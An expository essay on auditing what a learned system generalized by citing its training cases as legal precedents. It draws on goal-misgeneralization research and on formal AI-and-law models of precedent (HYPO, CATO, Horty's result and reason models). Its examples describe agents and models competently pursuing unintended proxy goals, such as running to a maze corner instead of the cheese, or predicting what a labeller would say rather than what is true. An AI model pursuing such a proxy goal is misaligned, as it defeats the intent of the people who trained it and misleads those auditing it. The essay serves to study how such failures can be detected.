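# Auditing What a Learned System Generalized by Citing Its Training Cases as Precedents

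## The problem: good behaviour in training can hide the wrong goal

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by its makers. It can therefore handle every training example well and still have learned a goal or rule that nobody intended. One idea for detecting this comes from the common law, the legal tradition of England and the United States, where courts decide new disputes partly by looking at how old ones were decided. An auditor would take a single decision of the system, look for the training cases that support it, and argue over the similarities and differences as opposing lawyers argue over earlier judgments. Researchers in AI and law have modelled legal reasoning on computers since the 1970s, and some now apply their models of precedent to machine learning.

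Training comes in two main forms. In supervised learning, the designers supply inputs with the outputs they want (the labels), and an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a model, often a neural network, until its outputs closely match the labels. In reinforcement learning, which needs no labels, the system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Either way, the designers choose the examples and the score but not the rule that the weights end up implementing, and they cannot simply read that rule from the weights of a large network.

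### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it for agents that learn from a reward *R*. When the environment changes, such an agent still acts capably but gets little reward, because it now appears to optimize some other reward *R′*. The paper calls *R* the intended objective and *R′* the behavioural objective.

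*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system. It starts from two settings of a model's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, which both score well on the training data but give different outputs on later inputs. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others, and on accidents such as the weights' random starting values.

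Many systems fail on unfamiliar inputs without pursuing any goal. An agent that Shah and colleagues examined failed this way in one test, but in another it competently pursued the wrong goal. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the outset, and during training an expert bot accompanied it and visited them in the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its capability, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing sensible. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. It had learned to follow its partner. Its skill made the outcome worse, since it scored well below zero, while an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0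 or 1.

For this reason, Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only when the model is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to do the task. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formal definition, in which the agent does as well as possible on the training objective wherever it was trained, but elsewhere does as well as possible on some other goal and very badly on the intended one.

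This can happen without a faulty reward or a wrong label. Friedl and colleagues imagine a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. One policy that fits those labels perfectly predicts whether the code is correct, and another predicts what the engineer would say. They differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which a model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data, from goal misspecification, in which the goal people gave it was a poor stand-in for what they wanted. The distinction matters for an audit that works through training cases, because a misspecified goal may leave cases in the data that a careful reader would call wrongly decided, whereas after goal misgeneralization the reader may find every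 case decided correctly.

### The cheese and the corner

Suppose an agent, drawn as a mouse, learns to run mazes. The walls change from maze to maze, but the cheese is always in the upper right corner, and the agent earns its reward by reaching the cheese. After enough training, it runs efficiently to the upper right corner of any maze. Its makers wanted it to learn "reach the cheese", but "reach the corner" would have earned the same reward in every training maze, so you can't tell from its training performance which goal it learned. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes like these, and when they moved the cheese, the agents ran to the corner.

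A maze with the cheese somewhere other than the corner is a separating case, an input on which two candidate goals lead to different decisions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a version of the same maze and call such inputs distinguishing levels. They point out that when these levels are rare in training, an agent that always runs to the corner loses so little reward overall that ordinary training can still produce it.

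It is harder to explain why training would produce an agent that seeks the corner rather than the cheese. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when that goal relies on simpler features, relies on features that the network's inductive biases favour, or brings reward more often than the real goal. These are tendencies, so no one can use them to predict which goal a particular agent will learn.

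Language models can go wrong in the same way without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6, by first asking the user for their values. The model did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both "ask for the values you lack" and "ask at least one question before you answer".

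### How a court uses precedent

In law, a precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law that later courts have to respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a later court in the common law must normally respect the earlier decision even if it thinks that decision was wrong, unless it has the power to overrule it. The later court may follow the precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that puts the new case outside the precedent's scope.

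The encyclopedia's example is a trustee, someone who holds property for another person's benefit, who wrongfully gives the property away. The first court orders the recipient to return it because three conditions hold: she received trust property, the transfer was in breach of trust, and she paid nothing. In a later case the same three conditions hold, but the recipient has since made a commitment in reliance on the gift, for instance by using the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it, but only through a narrower ruling that retains the three conditions, adds her reliance as a fourth, and leaves the outcome of the first case unchanged.

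Much depends on how broadly one reads a precedent. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with the firm. The decision might be about beverages, consumables, articles for human use, or anything that can injure people if its maker is careless. The bare facts and the result fit all of these readings. Lawyers choose among them by reading the whole judgment, especially the court's reasoning, though some doubt can remain. The mazes raise the same problem, since a run that was rewarded for ending at the cheese in the corner is a precedent for both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner".

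### Training data as decided cases

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, says that training data guides an AI model much as precedent guides a court. A judge with a new dispute looks for the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it, and a trained model extends the patterns in its data to a new input. Researchers in AI and law have made the comparison in a more technical way. In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022) match the machine-learning system to the court and the training data to its decided cases. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026), in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, likewise compare a yes-or-no prediction to a court ruling that rests on precedent. These researchers call the labelled training examples the case base, and the new input whose decision somebody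 wants to examine the focus case.

*AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications* (Prakken, 2025) gives an example from a company that predicts which customers will leave. The system predicts that John will stay, and a proponent of this prediction cites Maria, a customer who stayed and who, like John, had recently visited the company's website. An opponent distinguishes her case because Maria had also downloaded software, which John has not, and because John ignored the last mailing. The proponent replies that John downloaded a brochure, which shows a similar interest in the products, and that he stayed in touch by contacting the help desk. A manager who reads this exchange can judge whether downloading a brochure is as good a sign that a customer will stay as downloading software.

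The analogy is weaker than it first appears because a training case contains less than a legal precedent. A common-law judgment sets out the facts, the legal issue, the court's reasoning, its ruling and the result, whereas a labelled example has only the facts and the result. It lacks the material that lawyers use to decide whether the ginger beer case is about beverages or careless manufacture. Prakken and Ratsma (2022) acknowledge in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* that people may have decided the cases in a training set, but the method has no information about how those people reasoned. In the maze there was no reasoning to record, because the agent received the reward automatically when it touched the cheese.

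Past cases also affect new decisions differently in law and in a neural network. Lawyers look up a precedent, read it and put it before the court. A trained neural network has no access to its training cases and acts from weights that those cases helped to shape. So any citation of a particular training maze in support of what the agent did comes from the auditor or the auditor's software, not from the agent. The effect of a case can also depend on what came before it in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that goals from an early stage of training can persist through a later one, and that reversing two stages can change what the agent ends up pursuing. A case base is a plain set of examples and does not record that order.

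Caputo notes that earlier decisions may support several rules equally, and that a judge then chooses among them by considerations such as justice, equity or policy. In a network, inductive bias and chance determine the choice. This seems to me the most serious difference between a judge and a network for an audit, because goal misgeneralization arises exactly where the cases leave the choice open.

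### The auditor's question, and two things an auditor may want

An auditor who sees the cited training cases, and the argument over them, might notice that an agent has learned the wrong goal, but only when that goal leads to different behaviour from the right one. Suppose an agent in a maze runs to the upper right corner although the cheese is in the middle. To support the run, the auditor's software cites a training maze with similar walls, where running to that corner earned the reward. An opponent can object that the cheese was in the corner then and is not now. Anyone defending the citation must argue that the position of the cheese makes no difference, which an auditor who knows what the agent was meant to do will find hard to accept. If the cheese is back in the corner, however, the opponent has no objection to the same citation, whichever goal the agent has learned.

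How much an auditor may conclude from such an exchange depends on whether it justifies the system's output or explains it. A justification gives reasons that would support the output, while an explanation identifies what produced it, and these may differ. Prakken and Ratsma claim only to justify outputs with their method, which works from the training data and the system's outputs and never inspects the model. It shows under which assumptions the precedents would support a decision, and they warn that this account "can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". If one agent seeks the cheese and another seeks the corner, the method can offer the same justification for both runs when the cheese is in the corner.

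Justifications of this kind are also easy to produce. Peters and colleagues point out that the original method can justify any prediction, because it lets someone defending a prediction dismiss a difference without naming anything that compensates for it. The justifications can still be useful because, as Prakken and Ratsma intend, users can see the assumptions and decide whether to accept them. A user who rejects them has a reason to distrust the decision. But an auditor could catch a bad run to the corner this way and still not know whether the agent was pursuing the corner or had failed to see the cheese.

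A good record of correct outputs also doesn't show that a system learned the right goal. Some researchers in AI and law have taken high predictive accuracy as evidence that a model is legally correct. Prakken objects that this holds only if the system and the humans apply the same knowledge and reason with it in the same way. The cheese-and-corner agent fails that condition despite its perfect record in its training mazes.

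Specialists have not fully settled the difference between justifying a decision and explaining it. Van Woerkom and colleagues ended their 2022 presentation by asking what that difference is in this setting. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory of precedent as a way to analyse how machine-learning systems draw on training data, "or should draw on them". Similarly, Caputo observes that legal theory has found no way to rule out the possibility that a judge's stated reasons are a rationalization after the fact. Stated reasons are still useful in law, because other judges can test them and later courts can build on them. But an auditor who has to predict what an agent will do in the next maze needs to know what caused its behaviour in this one, which requires examining the trained network itself. Influence functions try to do this by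 estimating how an output would change if a given training example had counted slightly more or less.

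## Formal models of argument from precedent

Software that cites training cases as precedents needs rules for choosing a precedent and for deciding when a difference from the current case weakens it. Researchers in AI and law developed such rules using trade secret disputes in the United States. In these disputes, the plaintiff sues the defendant for misusing valuable information that the plaintiff owns, such as a recipe or a manufacturing process. No clear rule decides who wins, so courts weigh the facts favouring each side, and each decision becomes a precedent for later ones.

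### HYPO and the three-step argument

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed the program HYPO in the second half of the 1980s. HYPO took a set of decided trade-secret cases and the facts of a new dispute, and generated the arguments each side could make, without picking a winner.

HYPO compared cases along dimensions, which are features whose values are ordered by how strongly they favour a side. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret, and each further disclosure helps the defendant. Another is the plaintiff's security, which ranges from minimal measures, through controlled access to the premises and restrictions on visitors, to restrictions on the plaintiff's own employees. Each step up helps the plaintiff. Lawyers can also use dimensions to construct hypothetical cases that test an argument, for example by asking whether a plaintiff who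 won after telling five outsiders would still have won after telling five hundred. HYPO could argue from hypotheticals as well as from real precedents.

An argument in HYPO has three steps, which Prakken illustrates with an exchange from Ashley's book on the program. In the first step, the plaintiff cites *Bryce*, a case decided for the plaintiff, and points out that in both cases the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential.

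The defendant then distinguishes *Bryce*. In that case, the defendant had agreed not to disclose the information and the two products were identical, but neither is true in the new case. Competitors can also work out the new plaintiff's secret by reverse engineering (taking the product apart), which they could not do in *Bryce*. The defendant cites *Robinson* as a counterexample, because the plaintiff in that case had also disclosed information during negotiations and the defendant won.

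In the last step the plaintiff distinguishes *Robinson*, pointing out that she took security measures and that her opponent knew the information was confidential.

A difference between the cases weakens a citation only if the new case lacks something that helped the precedent's winner, or includes something that hurts that side and was absent from the precedent. For example, if the new plaintiff has an advantage that the plaintiff in *Bryce* lacked, the defendant gains nothing by mentioning it.

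### CATO and its hierarchy of factors

In the 1990s Vincent Aleven, working with Ashley, built a successor, CATO, which replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is a fact that is either present or absent and that favours one side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists CATO's 26 factors.

| Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|
| Bribery of an employee | Disclosure in negotiations |
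| Agreement not to disclose | Employee was the sole developer |
| Security measures | Agreement not specific |
| Former employee brought tools | Secrets disclosed to outsiders |
| Competitive advantage | Information about customers and suppliers |
| Restrictions on disclosures to outsiders | Information open to reverse engineering |
| Noncompetition agreement | Information independently generated |
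| Use of restricted materials | No security measures |
| Unique product | Information known to competitors |
| Identical products | Waiver of confidentiality |
| Defendant knew the information was confidential | Information obtainable elsewhere |
| Invasive techniques | Information actually reverse-engineered |
| Deception | Disclosure in a public forum |

The absence of a factor does not normally help the other side. Security is the one exception, and CATO handles it with two separate factors. A case has neither if the plaintiff did something to protect her secret but not enough to count in her favour.

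CATO keeps HYPO's three steps. The proponent of an outcome cites the precedent for that outcome that shares the most factors with the new case, whichever side those factors favour. The opponent distinguishes that precedent or cites a counterexample that shares at least as many factors with the new case. CATO mainly adds to the third step, where the proponent can also downplay a distinction by arguing that something else compensates for the difference or that the difference does not matter.

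To judge such replies, CATO arranges its factors in a hierarchy. Security measures and an agreement not to disclose both support a more abstract factor, that the plaintiff made efforts to keep the information secret, which in turn supports the conclusion that the information was a trade secret. Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent had an agreement not to disclose and the new plaintiff has none. The opponent can emphasize this distinction by moving up the hierarchy and arguing that, without an agreement, the new plaintiff made no effort at secrecy. The proponent can downplay it by substitution, pointing to the new plaintiff's security measures as evidence of the same effort. If the distinction is instead a new factor against the plaintiff, such as disclosure in negotiations, the proponent can downplay it by cancellation, arguing that the security measures offset it.

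A factor in CATO can substitute for another or cancel it only if the two have a common ancestor in the hierarchy. The reply is more persuasive when that ancestor is closer. So the hierarchy contains legal knowledge about which facts serve the same purpose, and people have to supply that knowledge.

### The result model

HYPO and CATO generate arguments for both sides, but neither defines when a precedent compels a court's decision. The philosopher John Horty proposed two definitions in 2011. One, the result model, uses *a fortiori* reasoning, under which a side that won on weaker facts must also win on stronger ones.

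Call the set of factors present in a case its fact situation. For a given side, write pro(*F*) for the factors in a fact situation *F* that favour that side and con(*F*) for the factors that favour its opponent. A case base forces a decision of *F* for the side if it contains a precedent *G* that the side won and for which

pro(*G*) ⊆ pro(*F*) and con(*F*) ⊆ con(*G*),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, the focus case has every factor that helped the winner of the precedent, and it has no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. The facts that violate this condition are the relevant differences between precedent and focus case:

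*D*(*G*, *F*) = (pro(*G*) \ pro(*F*)) ∪ (con(*F*) \ con(*G*)).

Here *A* \ *B* means the members of *A* that are not in *B*, and ∪ joins two sets. These differences are exactly the ones a lawyer in HYPO or CATO could use to distinguish the precedent. A precedent therefore forces a decision when nobody can distinguish it.

### A trade-secret example

Prakken and Ratsma give a small example in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*. It has one focus case and two precedents, which Bench-Capon names *Deceived* and *NoMeasures*.

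| Factor | Favours | *Deceived* (plaintiff won) | *NoMeasures* (defendant won) | Focus case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived the plaintiff | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
| Bribed an employee | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obtainable elsewhere | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverse-engineerable | Defendant | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosed to outsiders | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

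Take *Deceived* first, from the plaintiff's side. It has two factors for the plaintiff, deception and security measures, and the focus case lacks the deception. The focus case has two factors for the defendant, reverse engineering and disclosure, and *Deceived* lacks the reverse engineering. Hence

*D*(*Deceived*, focus case) = {deceived, reverse-engineerable}.

*NoMeasures* calls for the same comparison from the defendant's side. The defendant in that case benefited from two facts, that the information was obtainable elsewhere and that the plaintiff had disclosed it. Only the disclosure recurs in the focus case. Against the defendant, the focus case has bribery and security measures, and *NoMeasures* has only the bribery. Hence

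*D*(*NoMeasures*, focus case) = {obtainable elsewhere, security measures}.

Neither set is empty, so the case base forces neither outcome, and the focus case is a hard case. Two simple rules fit both precedents but give different outcomes in the focus case. "The plaintiff wins if she took security measures" favours the plaintiff, while "the plaintiff wins if the defendant deceived her" favours the defendant.

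A court also cannot choose between the precedents by checking whether one's differences from the focus case include the other's, because the two sets of differences never overlap when the precedents have opposite outcomes. A factor for the plaintiff counts against citing *Deceived* only if the focus case lacks it, and against citing *NoMeasures* only if the focus case has it, so it cannot count against both. The same holds in reverse for factors that favour the defendant.

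A lawyer for the plaintiff can still cite *Deceived* and answer both differences by substitution. Bribery can replace deception because both are questionable ways to obtain a secret. Information that is obtainable elsewhere and information that can be reverse engineered are both within competitors' reach, so one weakness can replace the other. *Deceived* then has exactly the factors of the focus case, so anyone who accepts the substitutions must accept that the plaintiff wins. Prakken and Ratsma build their argument game for classifiers on replies of this kind.

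Their definitions also let the lawyer argue that the missing deception does not matter because the information, unlike that in *Deceived*, was not available elsewhere. Bench-Capon objects that such a reply connects how the defendant got the information with how available it was, which are unrelated concerns. Prakken and Ratsma's model shows this reply beside the better one, and users have to know enough law to rank them.

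Bench-Capon's remedy is to organize the argument by issues, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret and whether the defendant used improper means. Nobody disputes that bribery is improper, so the absence of deception no longer matters. *NoMeasures* also stops being an effective counterexample on the issue of secrecy, because the plaintiff in that case took no security measures. Prakken describes later work in which van Woerkom and others take a related approach, applying the result model in stages. Precedents first settle intermediate questions, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and the answers are then used to reach the final decision.

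### Consistent and inconsistent case bases

A case base is consistent if there is no fact situation for which it forces both outcomes. *Deceived* and *NoMeasures* form a consistent case base. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an inconsistent pair of precedents. In the first, the plaintiff wins with security measures on her side and both reverse engineering and disclosure against her. In the second, the plaintiff loses on stronger facts, with security measures and deception on her side and only reverse engineering against her. If a new case contains all four factors, the first precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff and the second forces a decision for the defendant.

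Comparing the decided cases in a case base with one another is enough to determine whether the case base is consistent. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that if a case base forces both outcomes for some fact situation, real or imagined, it also forces the wrong outcome for at least one of its own cases.

Common-law courts settle such conflicts by following the more recent decision of the higher court, so Di Florio and her co-authors add time and a hierarchy of courts to the formal model. The labelled examples in a training set usually have no comparable ranking. Canavotto, in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, instead studies a version of Horty's theory that does not assume consistency.

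### The reason model

In the result model, a precedent consists of facts and an outcome. Horty's reason model adds the judge's reason, a set of factors favouring the winner that the judge considered sufficient for the decision. The decision gives this reason priority over all the losing side's factors in that case taken together. Adding factors that favour the winner to the reason, or removing some of the losing side's factors, preserves this priority. A case base is inconsistent if its decisions rank one set of factors both above and below another. A later court may decide either way, provided its decision does not introduce such an inconsistency.

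Suppose the court in *Deceived* gave the deception alone as its reason. Its decision then ranks {deceived} above {obtainable elsewhere, disclosed}. Suppose a later defendant also deceived the plaintiff, but this plaintiff had taken no security measures and had disclosed the secret to outsiders. The result model leaves the later case open because the plaintiff in *Deceived* had security measures. Under the reason model the plaintiff must win, because a decision for the defendant would rank {disclosed} above {deceived}, which contradicts the ranking from *Deceived*.

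The result model and the reason model agree when the judge's reason contains every factor in the winner's favour, so *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model. When the reason contains fewer factors, the precedent can settle more cases, because opponents cannot distinguish it by pointing out that the new case lacks a factor the judge did not rely on.

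Bench-Capon illustrates this with a real decision, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, about the recipe for a drink named Lynchburg Lemonade. The defendants argued that the recipe was no trade secret because others could easily duplicate it. The court held that ease of duplication did not by itself prevent the recipe from being a trade secret. Mason had taken security measures and his product was unique, but the court did not mention uniqueness when it answered this argument. Bench-Capon infers that security measures alone outweigh the ease of duplication. Under the result model, an opponent could still distinguish *Mason* from any case in which the product is not unique.

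In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty uses the reason model to argue that courts are better seen as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons than as making and amending rules.

Van Woerkom and colleagues, like others who treat training data as precedents, use the result model because labelled examples come without reasons. An auditor could add reasons by hand so that each training case would decide more new cases. But those extra decisions would depend on the auditor's view of why the label was right, which may be what the trained system failed to learn.

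### Precedents with dimensions

Factors lose information about degree. The result model can recover this information by comparing values on dimensions instead of sets of factors. Each fact situation *F* has a value *F*(*d*) on every dimension *d*. If a side won precedent *G*, then *F* must also be decided for that side if *F*(*d*) is at least as favourable to that side as *G*(*d*) on every dimension.

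Van Woerkom and colleagues illustrate this with a judgment about whether convicts are at high or low risk of reoffending, based on two dimensions, age and number of prior offences. They assume that youth and more prior offences both point towards high risk. If the case base contains a 30-year-old with five prior offences whom the decision-maker judged high-risk, that case forces the same judgment for a 24-year-old with ten. It doesn't force a judgment for a 24-year-old with three, because this person is younger but has a shorter record.

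Prakken and Ratsma rework their trade-secret example in the same way. The plaintiff in *Deceived* now restricts entry by visitors and has told 20 outsiders the secret. The plaintiff in *NoMeasures* has minimal security and has told five. In the focus case, the plaintiff controls access to the premises, which is a weaker measure than restricting visitors, and has told ten. The disclosures do not weaken a citation of *Deceived*, since the plaintiff in the focus case told fewer people. But security is now a third relevant difference between the two cases, which looked alike in this respect when security was a factor. The opponent of a citation can thus object to it on any dimension where the focus case is even slightly weaker, and a dataset with many numerical features will often contain such a dimension.

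Horty reports in *Modifying the reason model* that when he first extended the reason model to dimensions, it unexpectedly turned out to be equivalent to the result model. A judge's stated reason no longer added the constraint it had added with factors, and he had to change the definition to restore it.

### Landmarks

Many precedents in a large case base are redundant. Van Woerkom and colleagues define a landmark as a case whose outcome the rest of the case base does not force. They prove that if a case base forces a decision, one of its landmarks forces it too. Suppose a precedent *A* forces the outcome of a precedent *B*. Any focus case at least as strong as *B* is also at least as strong as *A*, so *A* forces everything that *B* forces. If another case forces the outcome of *A*, the same reasoning applies to that case. The case base is finite and contains no duplicates, so this chain must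 end at a landmark.

Consider their small example of six convicts.

| Age | Prior offences | Judgment | Landmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | Low risk | Yes |
| 35 | 5 | Low risk | Yes |
| 45 | 4 | Low risk | No |
| 30 | 2 | High risk | Yes |
| 35 | 7 | High risk | No |
| 40 | 3 | High risk | Yes |

The 45-year-old with four offences is not a landmark. He is older than the low-risk 35-year-old and has a shorter record, so the younger man's case already forces a low-risk judgment for him. The table is also inconsistent, because the high-risk judgment for the 40-year-old with three offences forces the same judgment for the 35-year-old with five, whom the decision-maker judged low-risk.

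In a larger case base, landmarks can greatly reduce the number of cases an auditor has to read. A dataset of 8,124 descriptions of hypothetical mushrooms, labelled edible or poisonous, has only 23 landmarks, so an auditor could read those 23 cases and know every decision that the whole dataset forces.

But landmarks can be atypical cases. Van Woerkom and colleagues also analysed the records of 5,873 people assessed by COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and found 88 landmarks. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend, and another was a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who did. Their features favoured the opposite outcome, so almost everyone else with the same outcome had features that supported it more strongly. The young man's record alone forces a prediction of "will not reoffend" for about 4,000 people, 1,765 of whom did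 reoffend. An exceptional or mislabelled case can therefore become the most powerful precedent in the case base.

### Case bases as classifiers

A machine-learning classifier assigns one label to every possible input. A case base does the same if it is consistent (it never forces two labels) and complete (it always forces at least one). Completeness is often impossible. In the example with age and prior offences, no precedent forces a decision for someone who is one year older than the oldest person judged high-risk and has one more offence than the longest record among those judged low-risk. He is too old for any high-risk precedent to force his case and has too many offences for any low-risk precedent to do so. Van Woerkom and colleagues use this construction to prove that, if the two numbers have no upper limit, no finite case base settles every case. Adding precedents never removes a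 forced decision in the result model, but some hard cases will always remain here.

Liu and colleagues connect case bases to classifiers that take any combination of factors and return a win for the plaintiff, a win for the defendant or no decision. Such a classifier is two-way monotone if a side that wins on some facts still wins after gaining factors in its favour or losing factors against it. They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when at least one two-way monotone classifier agrees with all its precedents. For the reason model, agreement also requires the classifier to find for the precedent's winner when the winner has only the factors in the judge's stated reason and the loser keeps all of theirs.

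The theorem implies that if a consistent case base does not force a win for one side, some monotone classifier agrees with every precedent and finds for the other side, because adding that decision keeps the case base consistent. When the precedents force neither outcome, there are two monotone classifiers that agree with every precedent but decide the new case differently. The two rules about security and deception are an example.

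The guarantee for forced cases depends on the classifier being monotone. Every monotone classifier that fits the precedents must give the forced answer, but training does not by itself make a neural network monotone. A network can therefore reproduce all its training labels and still give a different answer from the one those labels force in a new case.

### What the models assume about factors

All these definitions assume that each factor or dimension favours the same side whatever the other facts are. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote a counterexample that Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor published in 1998. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but someone may be glad to run in the rain on a hot day. Suppose that the runner stayed at home on a hot, dry day. If rain is a factor against jogging, a hot, rainy day has all the factors against running that the dry day had, plus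 rain, so the result model forces her to stay at home again. This decision is wrong even though the precedent and the formal inference from it are both correct.

A dimension can also change direction within its range. Prakken and Ratsma mention blood pressure, where low and high values are both signs of disease and normal values are a sign of health. No single ordering from low to high captures this. If higher pressure always counts towards disease, then a healthy patient with normal pressure becomes a precedent that forces the verdict "healthy" for someone alike in other respects whose pressure is dangerously low. A designer who knows some medicine can replace blood pressure with its distance from the normal range. With a less familiar feature, the designer may not notice that the ordering is wrong.

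When no expert sets the directions, researchers estimate them from the data, and the results depend on the method. Prakken and Ratsma used the correlation between each feature and the outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues compared this with logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the effects of all the features together. On the records of 7,010 customers of a fictional telephone company, switching to logistic regression raised the share of cases consistent with the rest from 59.2% to 95.6%, but it also raised the number of landmarks from 1,259 to 6,009. Most of the customers went from redundant precedents to landmarks, although their records and labels were unchanged. Part of the gain in consistency may arise only because cases that force the outcomes of few others have few chances to conflict.

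Prakken and Ratsma accept that their method may suit non-linear models, which include neural networks, less well because it assumes independence. This assumption fails even in the mazes with the cheese. Each run can be treated as a case whose outcome is "rewarded" or "unrewarded". The fact that the cheese is in the upper right corner favours a reward if the run ends in that corner and counts against one if the run ends elsewhere, so it has no fixed direction. The designer could avoid the problem with a single factor, "the run ends at the cheese", but only someone who already knew which goal the agent was meant to learn would think to define it.

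## What training cases can and cannot show about a learned goal

Before an auditor can cite a training case for or against a decision, someone has to work out what the case stands for. Lawyers face the same question about court judgments and still disagree about how to answer it, even though judgments include the court's reasoning.

### The rule behind a decision

The *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, of a precedent is the proposition of law that binds later courts. Other remarks in the judgment are *obiter dicta* and do not bind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges very rarely spell out the ratio of their own decisions, and when one does, the exact wording is not binding. Later courts have to construct the ratio themselves.

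In 1930 the jurist Arthur Goodhart proposed a way to find the rule a precedent sets without relying on the court's own statement of it. Lawyers would identify the material facts, meaning those necessary for the result, and treat the precedent as binding where those facts recur. The legal theorist Julius Stone objected that once lawyers put the court's reasoning aside, they have no coherent way to decide which facts were material, because the same fact has many true descriptions. For example, the woman who received trust property as a gift and had to return it gave nothing for it. She also gave too little, paid less than a reasonable price, paid less than the beneficiary would have accepted, and paid less than the trustee could have obtained on the open market. Each description yields a different rule. A later recipient who pays a token sum would not have to return the property under the first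 rule but would under all the others, and one who pays a reasonable price may still have to return it under the last.

Lücke, who defended a version of Goodhart's theory in 1989, thinks that the words "material" and "facts" in it are both ambiguous. "Facts" can mean classes of facts, which a later court applies like the conditions of a rule, or the actual facts of the precedent, which the court compares with the new facts by analogy. Lücke prefers the second meaning and takes "material" to mean important for justifying the decision. On this reading, nobody can identify the material facts without some idea of why the decision was right, and a labelled training case gives no reasons for its label.

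### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses teaching by example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another father takes off his own hat at the door and says that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out which details to copy, such as whether to use his left hand, do it slowly or put the hat under the seat. He manages because he knows roughly what adults find important and what sort of occasion a church service is.

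Hart argues that general words, like those in the first father's rule, run into the same trouble further on, even though the rule looks safer. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle. For roller skates or a child's electric toy car, there are reasons for and against using the word, and no convention settles the matter. Hart calls this the open texture of rules. In such cases, the official applying the rule has to treat the motor-car much as a judge treats a precedent, by asking whether the toy car is sufficiently like it in the relevant respects.

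The problem arises, in Hart's words, "because we are men, not gods". Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete, and more careful drafting would not change that. Those who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet there mattered more than letting people drive. They had not weighed quiet against the pleasure of children with toy cars, because nobody had thought of toy cars. The official who first meets a toy car therefore cannot find the answer in the lawmakers' aim. He can give good reasons for his decision, but he still has to choose between the competing interests, and his choice makes the aim more definite.

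Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, denied that judges are free to choose in this way. He argued that even where no rule covers a dispute, past decisions presuppose principles that bind the judge. She must look for the set of principles that best fits and justifies those decisions taken together, and he thought this would give one right answer in almost every dispute. Fit alone may not be enough. Caputo cites Dworkin's discussion of *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, in which a mother suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital rather than at the scene of the accident. Several resolutions were compatible with the precedents, so a judge following Dworkin's method would have to ask which had the best moral justification.

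Dworkin held that a precedent also influences disputes outside its own ruling. He called this influence its gravitational force and attributed it to the principles that justify the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* add that an earlier case has no such force if the court thinks it lacks a convincing rationale. Critics reply that courts treat nothing beyond the ratio as binding. They argue that if the underlying principles were binding, analogies would be too, and in practice they are not.

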